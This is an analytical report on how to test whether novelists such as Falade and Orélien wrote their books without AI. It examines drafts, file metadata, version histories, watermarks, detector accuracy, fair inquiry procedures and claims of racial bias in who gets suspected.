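Detectors and editors both judge a novel by its finished wording. Drafts, messages and file data can show how the author arrived at that wording, and Falade says he has plenty of them. His statement to The Bookseller, which Lewis quotes, lists "time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages". He also offered Sneider the file's metadata, the information a program stores in a document alongside the text. SmarterArticles likens the collection to the evidence in a fraud trial. The other side in a trial could examine that evidence, but none of the reports names an independent expert who has looked at Falade's records.

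### Drafts and the data inside a file

Drafts are most informative where they differ from the finished book. A novelist who works on a story for several years normally leaves behind abandoned chapters, scenes in the wrong order and characters whose names later changed. Somebody who had a chatbot write the book in a few weeks might have only one nearly complete text, or several that differ mainly in polish. But a chatbot can turn a finished chapter into a convincing rough draft within seconds, so how much a draft proves depends on the evidence for its date.

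A Word document contains some of that evidence, including its creation date, the name of the last person to save it, the number of saves and the total editing time. The editing time might be several hundred hours for a novel typed over many months, but only ten minutes for 80,000 words pasted in from a chatbot. By default, Word also gives each editing session a random number and attaches it to the text added in that session. A chapter that the author revised over twenty sittings will have many of these numbers, often several in one paragraph, while a pasted chapter may have just one.

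Innocent habits can destroy this information. If an author copies the finished novel into a clean file before sending it to an agent, the text in the new file will look pasted. Exporting the novel from another writing program can have the same effect. The author's old working files are therefore much more useful than the file the publishers received.

Metadata is also easy to fake. The creation date comes from the computer's own clock, which anyone can reset, and a person with modest technical skill can open the compressed folder and change the date. A document left open overnight may show hours of editing time even if nobody typed a word. So the metadata of a file that only Falade has held would prove little by itself. A copy outside his control, such as a draft attached to an old email or uploaded to cloud storage, would prove far more because the provider's server recorded the date.

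Even a securely dated draft can date only the wording it shares with the final manuscript. Suppose that Falade supplied a draft from 2021 and that 50,000 of the novel's 80,000 words matched it. Those 50,000 words would predate ChatGPT, and only the other 30,000 would remain in doubt. If the draft had the same plot but hardly a sentence in common with the novel, it would show that he had invented the story by 2021, but not who or what wrote the novel's prose.

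A coherent novel draft reliably dated to 2021 would be very strong evidence of human writing, though not proof. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020, and a few novelists were already trying out writing tools based on it. But those tools produced short passages and quickly lost track of a plot.

### Version histories and writing logs

Google Docs saves versions of a document on Google's servers, with Google's own times, so an author cannot backdate them. The history of a typed chapter shows sentences being added, changed and deleted over days or weeks, while a pasted chapter appears all at once. Some browser extensions can replay this history. Writers also paste in text from a phone, an older file or another program, so pasting doesn't prove that a chatbot wrote the chapter, but the examiner can then ask for the original.

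These histories are easy to lose. A copy of a Google document starts a new history, and deleting the original destroys the old one. Word keeps comparable versions if the author stores the document in Microsoft's cloud, but a personal account keeps only the last 25, so versions from the early months of a novel can disappear. Each save of a file on a laptop's own disk normally replaces the previous one.

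A determined cheat could retype a chatbot's novel by hand. At 40 words a minute, 80,000 words would take about 33 hours. Programs can also enter text one keystroke at a time, with artificial pauses and typing errors. But copied text tends to run straight from the first line to the last, whereas novelists go back, cut things and change their minds. To imitate this, the cheat would have to invent false starts and carry them through hundreds of pages. They would also have to begin before anybody was suspicious, because nobody could have forged in July 2026 a history that Google had been storing since 2023.

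Some software is designed to record the writing process. Grammarly's Authorship feature produces a report showing which text the writer typed, which they pasted and which came from an AI tool. Scrivener, a program popular with novelists, can keep dated snapshots of a chapter and a count of the words written each day. Such logs are useful only if the author turned them on at the start, and they cannot detect text the author copied by hand from a chatbot on a second device. The reports on the book deal do not mention which program Falade wrote in.

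### Notes, messages and emails

Notes usually contain plans, research, lists of characters and ideas the author later dropped. They are good evidence of who invented the story but weak evidence of who wrote its sentences, because a person can plan a novel in a notebook and then have a model write it. Paper notes are also hard to date, and anyone could copy them out after an accusation. Notes are more convincing when they contain actual sentences, or a mistake that appears in an early draft but not a later one.

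Dated messages can connect the notes to the drafts. If a friend complained in March that the villain knew something too soon, and the author fixed it in the April draft, the two records support each other. Many such exchanges would be hard to invent. General remarks like "finished another chapter today" prove much less, since somebody using a chatbot could send those too.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them, and it does not normally keep them on its servers after delivery, so the company could not confirm what Falade wrote to a friend in 2023. A screenshot is easy to fake, and an exported chat is a plain text file that anyone can edit. The friend's phone is a better check, because Falade could not alter the messages on it without the friend's help. Authors can lose messages innocently if they change phones without a backup or set them to delete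 automatically.

Falade's emails may be his most valuable records. Many email providers attach a cryptographic signature that covers a message's text and attachments, and usually its date. If even one letter is changed later, the signature no longer matches. An examiner needs the original message and the provider's public key from that time, so a picture of an email isn't enough. According to La Nación, Falade posted extracts on Instagram from 2021 messages and emails about the book. Genuine emails about the book would show that he was already working on it then, and any attached chapters could show much more.

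The AI tool that Falade says he used for research kept little search history, so a record of what he asked it is probably missing. If he had used an online chatbot, he could have downloaded his past conversations from his account, though he could not have proved that he had no second account. An examiner might still find the model on his device, along with the date he installed it and perhaps traces of deleted conversations. The lack of a history is consistent with his explanation, but it is equally consistent with someone using the tool to write chapters, so it is very weak evidence either way.

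### Questioning the author

An interview can test a claim of authorship much as a thesis defence does. The interviewer might ask why the reader learns of a death in chapter nine instead of chapter four, which scene was written first, or what a character was called in earlier drafts. People who wrote a book can usually discuss the alternatives they rejected, but someone who closely directed a chatbot and read the result many times might also be able to. An honest novelist may also have forgotten a decision made years earlier.

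Questions about the drafts are better than questions about the finished book, because the examiner can check the answers against the files. If the author says from memory that the hero originally had a sister, and a 2023 draft contains the sister, the answer and the draft support each other. The examiner should secure the files before the interview so that nobody can change them to fit the answers. The examiner could also ask the author to revise a page on the spot, although most people write less well when watched.

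Falade's agents questioned him for more than an hour, by his account. Whether anyone compared his answers with his drafts is unknown.

### What missing records prove

An author who cannot produce any drafts looks suspicious, but how suspicious depends on how many honest authors also have none. Suppose a publisher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a novelist wrote a book without AI-generated text. The table shows how that estimate changes depending on whether the novelist produces a convincing history of the writing. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

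| Honest novelists who have good records | Dishonest novelists who could fake them | Chance of honesty if records appear | Chance of honesty if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |

A lack of records is damaging if most honest novelists keep good ones, but if only 40% do, it lowers the publisher's estimate of the chance that the author is honest from 50% to 40%. If records are easy to fake, that mainly weakens the evidence from records an author does produce. As novelists hear about cases like Falade's, more of them will probably save everything, and publishers may become less forgiving of those who don't.

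Falade says the records exist, so if he never showed them to anybody, that would count against him more than it would against an author who had thrown old drafts away. But Plagiarism Today reports that he has hired a lawyer, and lawyers often advise clients to hold back evidence they may need in court. His silence since August is therefore only weak evidence that the records are poor.

### The metadata of Thélyson Orélien's drafts

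Another publisher did have an author's working files examined that autumn. The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien published a novel about migration, "C'était ça ou mourir" ("It Was Either That or Die"), with Éditions du Boréal in Quebec in March 2026 and with Grasset in France in August. On 21 September, hours after the novel won a French book prize, an account on the social network X published Pangram results suggesting that AI had generated much of it. *IA et Thélyson Orélien* (Bouhadjera, 2026) gives this chronology.

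Orélien's defence resembled Falade's. He said no sentence of the novel came from a machine and he had used digital tools only for research, particularly on foreign idioms. According to The Korea Times' *Canadian publisher says novelist Orelien used AI to write novel* (2026), he said he began writing in late 2017 and had a first draft of more than 300 pages in 2019. That draft could have settled most of the dispute if he could prove its date and if its wording resembled the published book's.

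Orélien set out to compile a record of his work, with Boréal's support, and then gave up. CityNews' *Quebec author abandons effort to document novel’s origins amid AI allegations* (2026) reports that the idea was his and that Boréal accepted his decision, although it would have preferred definitive answers. The publisher received the manuscript on 12 September 2025 and could not verify anything that happened before then. Orélien said he had nothing to prove to his accusers. Giving up looks bad for an author who claims to have had a complete draft in 2019, but people also abandon such efforts because they are exhausted or no longer expect anyone to believe them.

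In 98.5 FM's *Les Éditions du Boréal se séparent de l'auteur*, the columnist Hugo Meunier said that Orélien claimed to have submitted the manuscript in 2019, six years before Boréal received it. The Korea Times and CityNews report only that he finished a first draft in 2019. An author can finish a draft and wait six years to send it to a publisher, so the dates conflict only if Orélien actually said "submitted".

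Boréal then gathered all the available working versions and hired an outside analyst. On 21 October, a week after defending its decision to keep selling the book, Boréal announced that the analysis had found "traces of AI tags in the metadata of certain documents", and that AI had therefore played a part in the writing. It ended its relationship with Orélien, including a contract for a second novel, and said it would not reprint the first.

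Metadata is more direct evidence than a Pangram score. Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* explains that it may preserve traces of the programs used on a document. But a tag alone cannot show whether an AI tool corrected a paragraph, rephrased it, looked up a fact or wrote a chapter. Boréal did not identify the tags, the software that left them or the analyst. It admitted that it did not know how much AI had contributed and would probably never find out.

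Whether the tags contradict Orélien's account depends on what they were. Web links copied from ChatGPT, for example, often have the chatbot's name in the address. If Orélien had pasted such a link into a draft while checking a historical date, the draft would contain a trace of AI even if it had no generated sentences. If the tags marked whole chapters as the output of a text generator, they would contradict his account outright. Boréal has published nothing that would let outsiders tell which of these is true. It would also help to know the dates of the tagged files, and whether they were chapters, notes or something else.

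Boréal said it broke with Orélien because it had lost trust in him. He had assured the publisher several times that he had never used AI to create the novel, according to PressAfrik's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, which reproduces an article from the Montreal newspaper Le Devoir. Yet he had told the news agency AFP earlier in October that he had used tools for research. If the tags came from that research, Boréal had found evidence of something he had already admitted in public. Falade's assurance to his agents is similarly unclear, since it may or may not have covered research.

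On the day of the announcement, Orélien told the French newspaper Libération that he had used AI "in the creative process" for "historical research". He said that he had explained everything to those close to him, but that he did not think his words counted for anything at the moment.

Bouhadjera also mentions that the French book-trade site ActuaLitté found a phrase resembling an instruction to a chatbot in an article published in September 2023 on a website that Orélien ran. Because the phrase was in an article, it does not establish how he wrote the novel. An instruction left by mistake in the middle of a chapter would be much stronger evidence than an unexplained tag, because it would suggest that the text around it came from a chatbot.

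Boréal had sold the novel to 26 foreign publishers and told them what it knew. On 13 November one of them, the German house Rowohlt, cancelled the translation it had planned for spring 2027. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach KI-Vorwurf* (2026) reports that Rowohlt said undisclosed use of generative AI undermines the link between a literary work and its author's own creative achievement. Rowohlt cited Boréal's analysis and other recent information, so its decision is not a second, independent finding.

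Retellings also overstated the evidence. taz's *Rowohlt-Verlag zieht Konsequenzen* calls the book an AI-written novel in its headline. Orélien's German translator, Jürgen Ritte, had dismissed the accusation as nonsense, arguing that AI could not write such a book, and the newspaper comments that he was apparently mistaken. Ritte's argument is poor, since models now imitate established authors well, but Boréal had established only that somebody used AI at some point in the process.

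An examiner could look for similar tags in Falade's working files. Any that turned up would raise the same questions about what had left them there. A lack of tags would not clear him, because copying plain text into a new document may remove them.

### Rules about disclosure and detection

Reconstructing how an author wrote a book is much harder than asking beforehand. Boréal now plans to ask its authors whether they used AI and how. Its co-director, Renaud Roussel, told Le Devoir that the publisher would accept very limited uses, such as research, but that style, structure and language must remain the artist's own. That rule would allow the research that Orélien and Falade describe if they disclosed it. Roussel did not intend to use a detector, even when there were serious doubts.

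The French group Madrigall, which owns Gallimard, will instead run its publishing houses' manuscripts through detection software from January 2027, according to ActuaLitté's *Au feu, les pompiers... la comptine brûlée*. A disclosure form does little to stop an author who is willing to lie, and a detector can catch some of those authors. But it makes more sense to use the two together, because a high detection score means something different for an author who has already disclosed heavy editing with AI.

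Jane Friedman expects publishers to end up relying on a mix of technical tools, human judgement and a closer relationship with the author. She told KERA News that the honour system was broken and that she had yet to see a workable process that everyone would agree on. Silman found in August that agents were divided too.

On 14 October 2026 the Society of Authors, which represents British writers, launched a voluntary charter on AI with the Authors Guild and organisations from Australia, Canada and New Zealand. Publishers, agents and prize organisers who signed it would promise to be open about their use of AI, assess the risks and respect creators' rights. *Une charte pour encadrer l'IA* (Solym, 2026) reports that many members of the Society objected that the charter accepted generative AI in some circumstances, and that the Society withdrew after a week. The commitments Solym lists concern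 how companies behave, and would not have given Falade's agents a way to investigate a suspicious manuscript.

### Certificates and watermarks

The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark depends on the author's word. The author registers a book, attests that a person wrote the text, and receives a licence to use the Guild's logo on it. The Guild does not inspect the drafts first. The mark's main advantage over a bare promise of "no AI" is a written definition of what the promise covers. That definition would allow the research Falade describes, so he could truthfully claim the mark if his account is right. But a publisher that already doubted his word would learn little from the mark.

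A watermark does not depend on anyone's word. It is a hidden statistical pattern that a chatbot's developer builds into the wording. In one well-known design, the program uses each word, together with a secret key, to divide the possible next words into two equal groups, "green" and "red". The model then chooses green words slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers notice nothing, but somebody with the key can count the green words. Ordinary human text should contain about half. For a passage of *n* words with *g* green ones, the test is

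*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) ÷ √(*n*/4)

where a higher *z* means that chance is a less likely explanation. If 140 words out of 200 are green, *z* is about 5.7, and the odds of that happening by chance are less than one in 100 million. Google has marked text from its Gemini models since 2024 with SynthID, which uses a more elaborate version of the idea.

Editing weakens the pattern. If revision leaves only 110 of the 200 words green, *z* drops to 1.4, and about one human passage in twelve would score that high by chance. The pattern is easier to detect in a longer text. In an 80,000-word novel with the same 55% share of green words, *z* would be about 28, which is practically impossible by chance. Retyping the text removes the metadata but not the watermark, which is in the words themselves.

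Boréal found the tags in the files' metadata, so they were a different kind of trace from invisible watermarks. Readers could easily confuse the two because Le Devoir's article mentions watermarks straight after describing the tags.

Watermarks would probably not help much in Falade's case. A clear watermark would be strong evidence that text had passed through a particular company's model, but the absence of one would be almost no evidence of who wrote the novel. Someone who runs an open-source model on their own device controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Rewriting a text with a second model can also remove it.

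### How a fair inquiry could proceed

Agents and publishers had no agreed procedure in July 2026, but several people and organisations have proposed or tried parts of one. Gotham Ghostwriters asks writers in its guidelines to list each use of AI, Pangram advises its customers to talk to the writer about how they drafted the text, and Boréal collected the drafts and paid for an outside analysis. Falade wanted a proper chance to explain his process and objected to software tests run without his consent. SmarterArticles complains that his case had no standard of proof and no appeal. The table puts these ideas into a workable order and compares them with what happened to his book.

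| Step | Falade's case, according to the reports |
|---|---|
| Agree which uses of AI are acceptable and have the author list their own | The agents say they asked about AI and accepted his assurance. Nobody has published the question or a written list. |
| Show the author the passages that caused concern | An editor had doubts about certain passages. It is unclear whether Falade saw which ones. |
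| Secure drafts, messages and file histories | He says he has them. The agents have not said whether they asked for them. |
| Question the author about the text and keep a record | He describes more than an hour of questions, and there was another conversation on 29 July. Neither side has published a record. |
| Have an independent examiner compare the answers with the files | There is no sign that anyone did this. |
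| Test the whole novel and the author's older work with a detector, with consent | The agents declined to use one. Publishers Lunch reported a score, and Falade says he never consented to a test. |
| Give the author the findings and time to reply | He says the agency dropped him within six hours of the rumours. |
| Explain the decision and allow an appeal | Gerald said that Falade's answers had changed, without giving details. No report mentions an appeal. |

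The agents did at least part of what a fair inquiry requires. They talked to Falade before withdrawing the book, and they didn't treat a detector's score as proof. According to Arts Lounge NYC's *Artificial intelligence allegations a modern gatekeeping a commentary on Falade saga* (2026), an editor suggested in a meeting that they run the manuscript through detection software, and Gerald did not support the idea, which was a defensible choice at the time.

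The biggest departures were the speed of the decision and the apparent lack of any outside examination. Falade told The Guardian that within six hours of the first rumours, his agency had dropped him and his deals were on hold. Boréal took a month from the first public accusations to its final decision. PYMNTS's *The Real Question Isn’t Whether AI Wrote It* quotes Falade's account but wrongly states that he had the deal for six hours.

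Agents and publishers are not courts, and the agents had a reason to hurry because other publishers were still considering the manuscript. They could have told those publishers that the sale was on hold while somebody examined the drafts. A reasonable doubt was enough to justify a pause, and the agents could have ended it if the drafts supported Falade's account. Withdrawing the book in an email to several publishers, which reached a journalist the same night, was much harder to undo and called for stronger evidence.

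Pan African Review's *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* accepts that publishers may investigate whether an author misled them, but objects to treating passages that sound like AI as evidence that no human wrote them. Examining drafts before deciding partly meets that objection. An editor's unease about the prose is reason enough to ask for drafts, which can then confirm or remove the suspicion. If nobody examines them, the publisher may decide the case on that unease alone.

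Boréal's inquiry went further than the agents', but Boréal has not published the analysis, and it is unclear whether Orélien could respond to the findings before the announcement. A publisher that has millions at stake, or has just spent weeks defending an author in public, is also not the best judge of that author's files. Boréal says it will not act as an investigator of its authors, now or in future. An examiner chosen by both sides could read private messages and unpublished drafts without releasing them, and report only which parts of the novel they support the author's account of writing. The examiner's fee would be small beside a $2 million advance, but most first novels sell for a tiny fraction of that, and their authors could rarely afford it.

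## Whether race and language affected who was suspected

Falade's files could show how he wrote the novel, but not whether anyone would have doubted a white author in the same position. Falade believes that race made a difference. In a statement to The Guardian, quoted in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (Katsha, 2026), he said that three Black authors had received major publishing deals in 2026 and that all three later had deals "cancelled or disrupted" after suspicions about AI. He saw "a troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work could not be the writer's own. He added that popular white writers who have talked publicly about using AI are "still doing fine".

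According to Reporter.gr, Falade wrote on Instagram that people used to accuse writers of colour of plagiarism and now accuse them of using AI whenever they land a lucrative deal, while white authors constantly boast of using it.

Katsha thinks the other two authors are Mia Ballard and H.M. Wolfe, who wrote the romance "Daggermouth". Arts Lounge NYC reports that Wolfe lost her deal, but Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, writes that Wolfe's publisher supported her and that the book reached number one on The New York Times bestseller list in August. If Falade meant these authors, two of the three lost deals, and "disrupted" must refer to the public accusation in Wolfe's case.

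### Are Black authors suspected more often?

Falade's charge contains three claims: that people more often suspect Black authors of using AI, that they suspect them on weaker evidence, and that they punish them more for the same conduct. Any of these could be true without the others.

To test the claim about frequency, a researcher would need to know how many authors of each race sold comparable books and how many of them came under suspicion. The number of suspected Black authors alone would not show whether they were suspected at a higher rate. Suppose agents sold 400 big novels in a year, 20 of them by Black authors, and publishers suspected three of those 20, or 15%. If publishers also suspected 57 of the other 380 authors, the rate would be 15% for everyone. If they suspected only six of the 380, Black authors would be more than nine times as likely to face suspicion.

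Nobody has published such a count, and news reports are a poor substitute because journalists write about prizes and seven-figure deals. The writer whom Emma Dries turned down over AI, for example, remains anonymous. The famous cases are also not independent of each other, since The Atlantic published Pangram results for both Wolfe's book and "The Blue Fighter". That story won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026. Kundizeza denies using AI.

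NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) states that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. But the Caine Prize is for African writers, so any accusation against its winner was likely to involve a Black author. Financialradars reports that suspicion in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize fell on John Edward DeMicoli of Malta and Sharon Aruparayil of India as well as the Trinidadian winner, Jamir Nazir, but does not mention anyone's race.

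Unlike the publishing cases, a survey of American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media allows accusation rates to be compared by race. It covered 1,045 parents and one teenage child of each. *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused of Using AI* (Klein, 2024) reports that 20% of Black teenagers said that someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-generated, compared with 7% of white and 10% of Latino teenagers. If about 150 of the teenagers were Black, the margin of error on their figure would be roughly six points, too small to explain the gap with white teenagers. But nobody checked whether the accusations were false, and the survey can't separate teachers' suspicions from software errors. It supports the idea that suspicion can fall unequally, but doesn't show that this happens in publishing.

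Even a perfect detector would not prevent bias in whose manuscripts editors check. Suppose two groups of authors each submit 1,000 manuscripts, and 50 from each group are AI-generated. If editors check 800 manuscripts from the first group and 200 from the second, they will catch about 40 authors in the first and 10 in the second. Every accusation would be correct, but the first group would face four times as many. In *How accurate is Pangram AI Detection on ESL?* (Emi, 2025), Pangram co-founder Bradley Emi similarly warns teachers that checking non-native speakers more often because of a subconscious suspicion is itself a form of bias.

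### Weaker evidence and harsher punishment

If people accuse Black authors on weaker evidence, those accusations should be right less often than accusations against white authors. Economists test for bias in police searches similarly. But this method requires knowing who used AI, which the two sides dispute. The Caine Prize and the Commonwealth Foundation both investigated and cleared their winners, though Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score. A researcher could avoid this problem with an experiment that sends editors the same chapters under different names and biographies and counts how many editors raise the possibility of AI use.

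Testing the claim about punishment would require comparing authors of different races who did the same thing, were equally open about it and had similar careers. Falade did not name the white writers he had in mind. One possible example is the Polish Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk, whose remarks about AI at an event in Poznań spread online in 2026. According to techyes, she then clarified that she uses AI but had not used it to write her forthcoming book. Falade gave a similar account of his own work, and no publisher is known to have dropped Tokarczuk. But she had published acclaimed novels for decades before ChatGPT, and there is no sign that her agent stopped believing her.

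The accusation against Freddie deBoer, a white essayist, concerned one essay rather than a book deal. The InSneider mentions James Frey, also white, whose 2003 memoir "A Million Little Pieces" turned out to be partly invented. Frey found plenty of work afterwards and recently published his twelfth book. His case suggests that publishers can forgive a white author for deceiving readers, though it is only one example, from long before chatbots.

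Writers who admit using AI can also lose opportunities, even when nobody accuses them of lying. In *Confessions of an award-winning AI memoirist* (2026), Luke Stoffel describes winning a Benjamin Franklin Award from judges who knew he had used AI for the book. But he writes that agents and publishers "vanish" as soon as he explains his method. Stoffel does not mention his race, so his experience is not evidence for or against a racial double standard.

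None of these writers closely matches Falade. The best comparison would be a white debut novelist with a seven-figure deal whose agents stopped believing the writer's denial of AI use, but no such writer appears in the coverage.

### The benefit of the doubt

Falade's background may have protected him at first. Sneider heard that bidders may have dismissed early suspicions of AI and attributed any confusion to a language barrier.

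If that second-hand report is right, some editors made allowances for Falade that they might not have made for an American. Those allowances would still have rested on a stereotype, because English is Nigeria's official language and the main language of its schools and universities. They may also have hurt Falade, because if an editor had questioned the prose before the bidding, he could have shown his drafts while there was still time to examine them. Sneider's report does not refute the charge of bias, since different editors may have reacted to his background in opposite ways.

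### Whether Nigerian English resembles chatbot prose

Pan African Review argues that editors and detectors may mistake the writing of people educated in Africa for AI output. British-influenced schools in Nigeria, Kenya and Ghana taught generations of pupils to value correctness and formal structure. A Nigerian in America may therefore write "whilst" and "amongst", or "kindly" where a colleague would write "please", and a Lagos lawyer may use a long, balanced sentence to signal seriousness. An American who associates polished, formal English with ChatGPT could easily assume that AI wrote such prose.

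The argument is plausible for a human reader with little experience of Nigerian English. It is harder to apply to Falade's manuscript because nobody has published the passages that worried the editor. Arts Lounge NYC (2026) reports that the hero, Femi Johnson, comes from Lagos, so some of the book's English may be Nigerian on purpose. But Falade's research question about the American word for "wardrobe" suggests he was making at least some of the vocabulary less Nigerian.

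Spellings and words such as "whilst" would also be odd evidence of AI, since GPT-4.1 tended to Americanise the British detective stories it rewrote. Balanced sentences are more likely to be mistaken for AI writing, since critics of AI prose also complain about its symmetry.

### The 2023 study of non-native English

People who say that detectors discriminate usually cite a Stanford-led study from 2023. Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, but they made almost no errors on the American ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* reports that at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays and that all seven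 flagged 18 of them.

Those detectors relied on how predictable the wording was, and people still learning English tend to use a smaller range of words. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how researchers tested this explanation. They had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the eighth-graders' vocabulary, the detectors flagged more of their essays.

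The study gives little support to the argument about formal Nigerian English, because the early detectors penalised simple, predictable wording, whereas Pan African Review describes elaborate wording. A doctoral student who studied in English throughout school also differs greatly from someone sitting a foreign-language exam.

### Newer tests on learners' English

Results vary widely between current detectors. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on academic papers by non-native speakers. On papers written before ChatGPT, one detector flagged 100% and another 0.0%. After professional human editing, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while another's fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. A claim that AI detectors are or are not biased therefore means little unless it is about a specific detector. The study did not test Pangram or any other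 commercial detector.

Pangram's own results are much better. Emi reports that it wrongly flagged eight of 25,021 texts by English learners, or 0.032%. At the company's usual rate of 0.01%, two or three errors would be expected, and eight or more would happen by chance only about once in 240 such tests. The detector therefore probably does make slightly more mistakes on learners' English, although Emi says the rate is not significantly higher than usual. Such errors are still very rare, at about one in 3,100 texts.

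In November 2026, GPTZero reported that its version 5.0 produced no false positives in any racial or ethnic group on 10,402 essays by American school students, including 914 by English learners. With a sample of 914, the true false positive rate for English learners could still be as high as about 0.3%. GPTZero was testing its own product, and the test covered student writing rather than novels.

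Second-language writers can also be flagged for using AI to correct their English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* found that GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49% of lightly AI-edited texts, and Pangram flagged more. These are not false positives in the ordinary sense, because AI did change the wording. But a rule that treats light editing as cheating will affect people who need help with English more than people who don't.

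### Tests on African and African American English

Much less research covers African writers. *Who Writes What* (2025), which examined how authors' characteristics affect detectors, used mostly texts by Asian learners. 24tv.ua's *Искусственный интеллект вновь одержал победу*, a Russian-language summary of The Atlantic's article on Kundizeza, notes that scholars have done too little research on how well detectors work for authors of different backgrounds.

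In a small test relevant to Falade's case, The Atlantic's Vauhini Vara ran 25 earlier Caine Prize-winning stories through Pangram, which classified all of them as human. This is good evidence that Pangram does not routinely mistake African literary fiction for AI, but with only 25 stories, the true error rate could still be as high as about 11%. The measured error rate also depends on who wrote "The Blue Fighter", which is disputed. If the Caine Prize is right that Kundizeza wrote it himself, Pangram made a serious error on one of 26 winning stories.

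Pangram also classified an older story by Kundizeza as human-written, which counts against the idea that his natural style confuses the detector. Kundizeza replied that a writer can change style and improve a great deal in five years or more (Mutsaka, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize Winner Rejects Claim He Used AI*).

In *Does African Writing Sound Like AI?*, the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux ran Pan African Review's archive through Pangram, which flagged none of the articles from before language models and a growing share of later ones. If African English itself triggered the detector, it should have flagged some of the older articles too. The blogger openly admires Pangram, and the articles are nonfiction, but comparing one publication over time is a sensible way to separate dialect from AI use. Pangram also gave the Review's essay about Falade a score of 100% AI. That score alone could be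 a correct detection or an example of the error the essay warns about, and it wouldn't refute the essay's argument either way.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, in which the researchers treated flags as errors. They did not separate the pages by dialect, so the error rate for a small group could be higher than the average. For example, if Nigerian writers wrote 1% of the pages, including both that were flagged, their error rate would be about 1%.

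*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open-source detectors on African American English. The table shows the share of human-written texts that each detector correctly classified as human.

| Detector | Black students' essays | White students' essays | African American English posts | Standard American English posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 87% | 86% | 20% | 35% |
| E5-small | 29% | 21% | 71% | 97% |
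| Radar | 66% | 65% | 52% | 72% |
| ZipPy | 21% | 17% | 98% | 99% |

All four detectors did slightly better on Black students' essays than on white students'. Three did much worse on posts in African American English than on those in standard English. The detectors therefore seem to respond to dialect rather than to the writer's race, which they are not given. Most were too inaccurate to use on anyone, and Nigerian English differs from African American English, so the figures are little help in judging Pangram's result for Falade.

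### Whether readers suspect some writers more

Human readers often know an author's race, and Falade met editors during the sale. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman tested whether this knowledge affects suspicion of AI use. They showed American adults press releases of 300 to 400 words, each with the name and photograph of an invented freelance writer. People had written all the texts, but the researchers made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare synonyms. Participants judged whether each freelancer had used AI and rated how likely they would be to hire that person.

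In the experiment on race, 334 participants suspected Black freelancers 37.2% of the time and white ones 40.2%, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a separate experiment, participants suspected freelancers with East Asian names and faces 42.0% of the time, compared with 35.1% for white Americans. This difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for writing style, so the evidence on nationality is inconclusive.

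The experiment weakens the claim that Americans are generally more likely to suspect Black writers of using AI, but it did not test Falade's situation. The Black freelancers had American names, such as Darius Washington, and wrote routine press releases. Falade says suspicion arises when a Black writer's work attracts significant attention, but none of the freelancers had won a prize or received a huge advance. The participants were also not editors.

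Participants' willingness to hire a freelancer fell from around 75 out of 100 to about 40 as their suspicion increased, and the drop was similar for every group. If publishing works the same way, bias in who is suspected would harm Black authors even if publishers treated all suspected authors alike.

NewsOne's *Black Students Are Disproportionately Falsely Accused Of Using AI To Cheat* reports that Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University has begun a two-year study of how American teachers judge Black students. A similar study of editors would be more useful for Falade's case.

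### The debate among writers

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the AI accusations were a new way of policing Black people's intelligence and humanity. "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism," she said. Radical Books Collective, which organises literary events, wrote of "digital lynchings" and named Nazir, Falade, Orélien and Kundizeza.

Kundizeza has been more cautious. According to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*, he called the accusations "another form of gatekeeping" but did not draw a firm conclusion about bias. He also pointed out that The Atlantic had never covered the Caine Prize before. It is fair to ask who attracts scrutiny, although a magazine may simply find a scandal more newsworthy than a prize.

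Paul Olayioye, in Arts Lounge NYC, sees the dispute as part of a longer history. Publishers repeatedly rejected Chinua Achebe's "Things Fall Apart", and a critic suggested that Amos Tutuola's "The Palm-Wine Drinkard" owed a lot to non-African folk tales. The remark about Tutuola is closer to Falade's case, because it questioned where an African writer's work came from. Publishers reject many good novels, so Achebe's experience is weaker evidence of bias.

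Courquet-Lesaulnier, a Black writer working on a novel, objects to a double standard in which publishers use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters while writers lose their reputations because of a detector's result. She also notes that Vara has written with AI. She does not think that every allegation is racially motivated or that Black writers should escape scrutiny. Much of her complaint is that publishers and journalists have more freedom to use AI than authors do, which could be unfair to white authors as well.

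Others reject the charge that AI detectors are racist. Tuhin Chakrabarty, who studies AI writing, questions it in *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?* (2026). Chakrabarty describes the exposure of "Daggermouth" as an unintended consequence of a paper measuring AI's impact on literature. Scanning books without regard to who wrote them avoids the bias of choosing which authors to check. Wolfe denies using AI.

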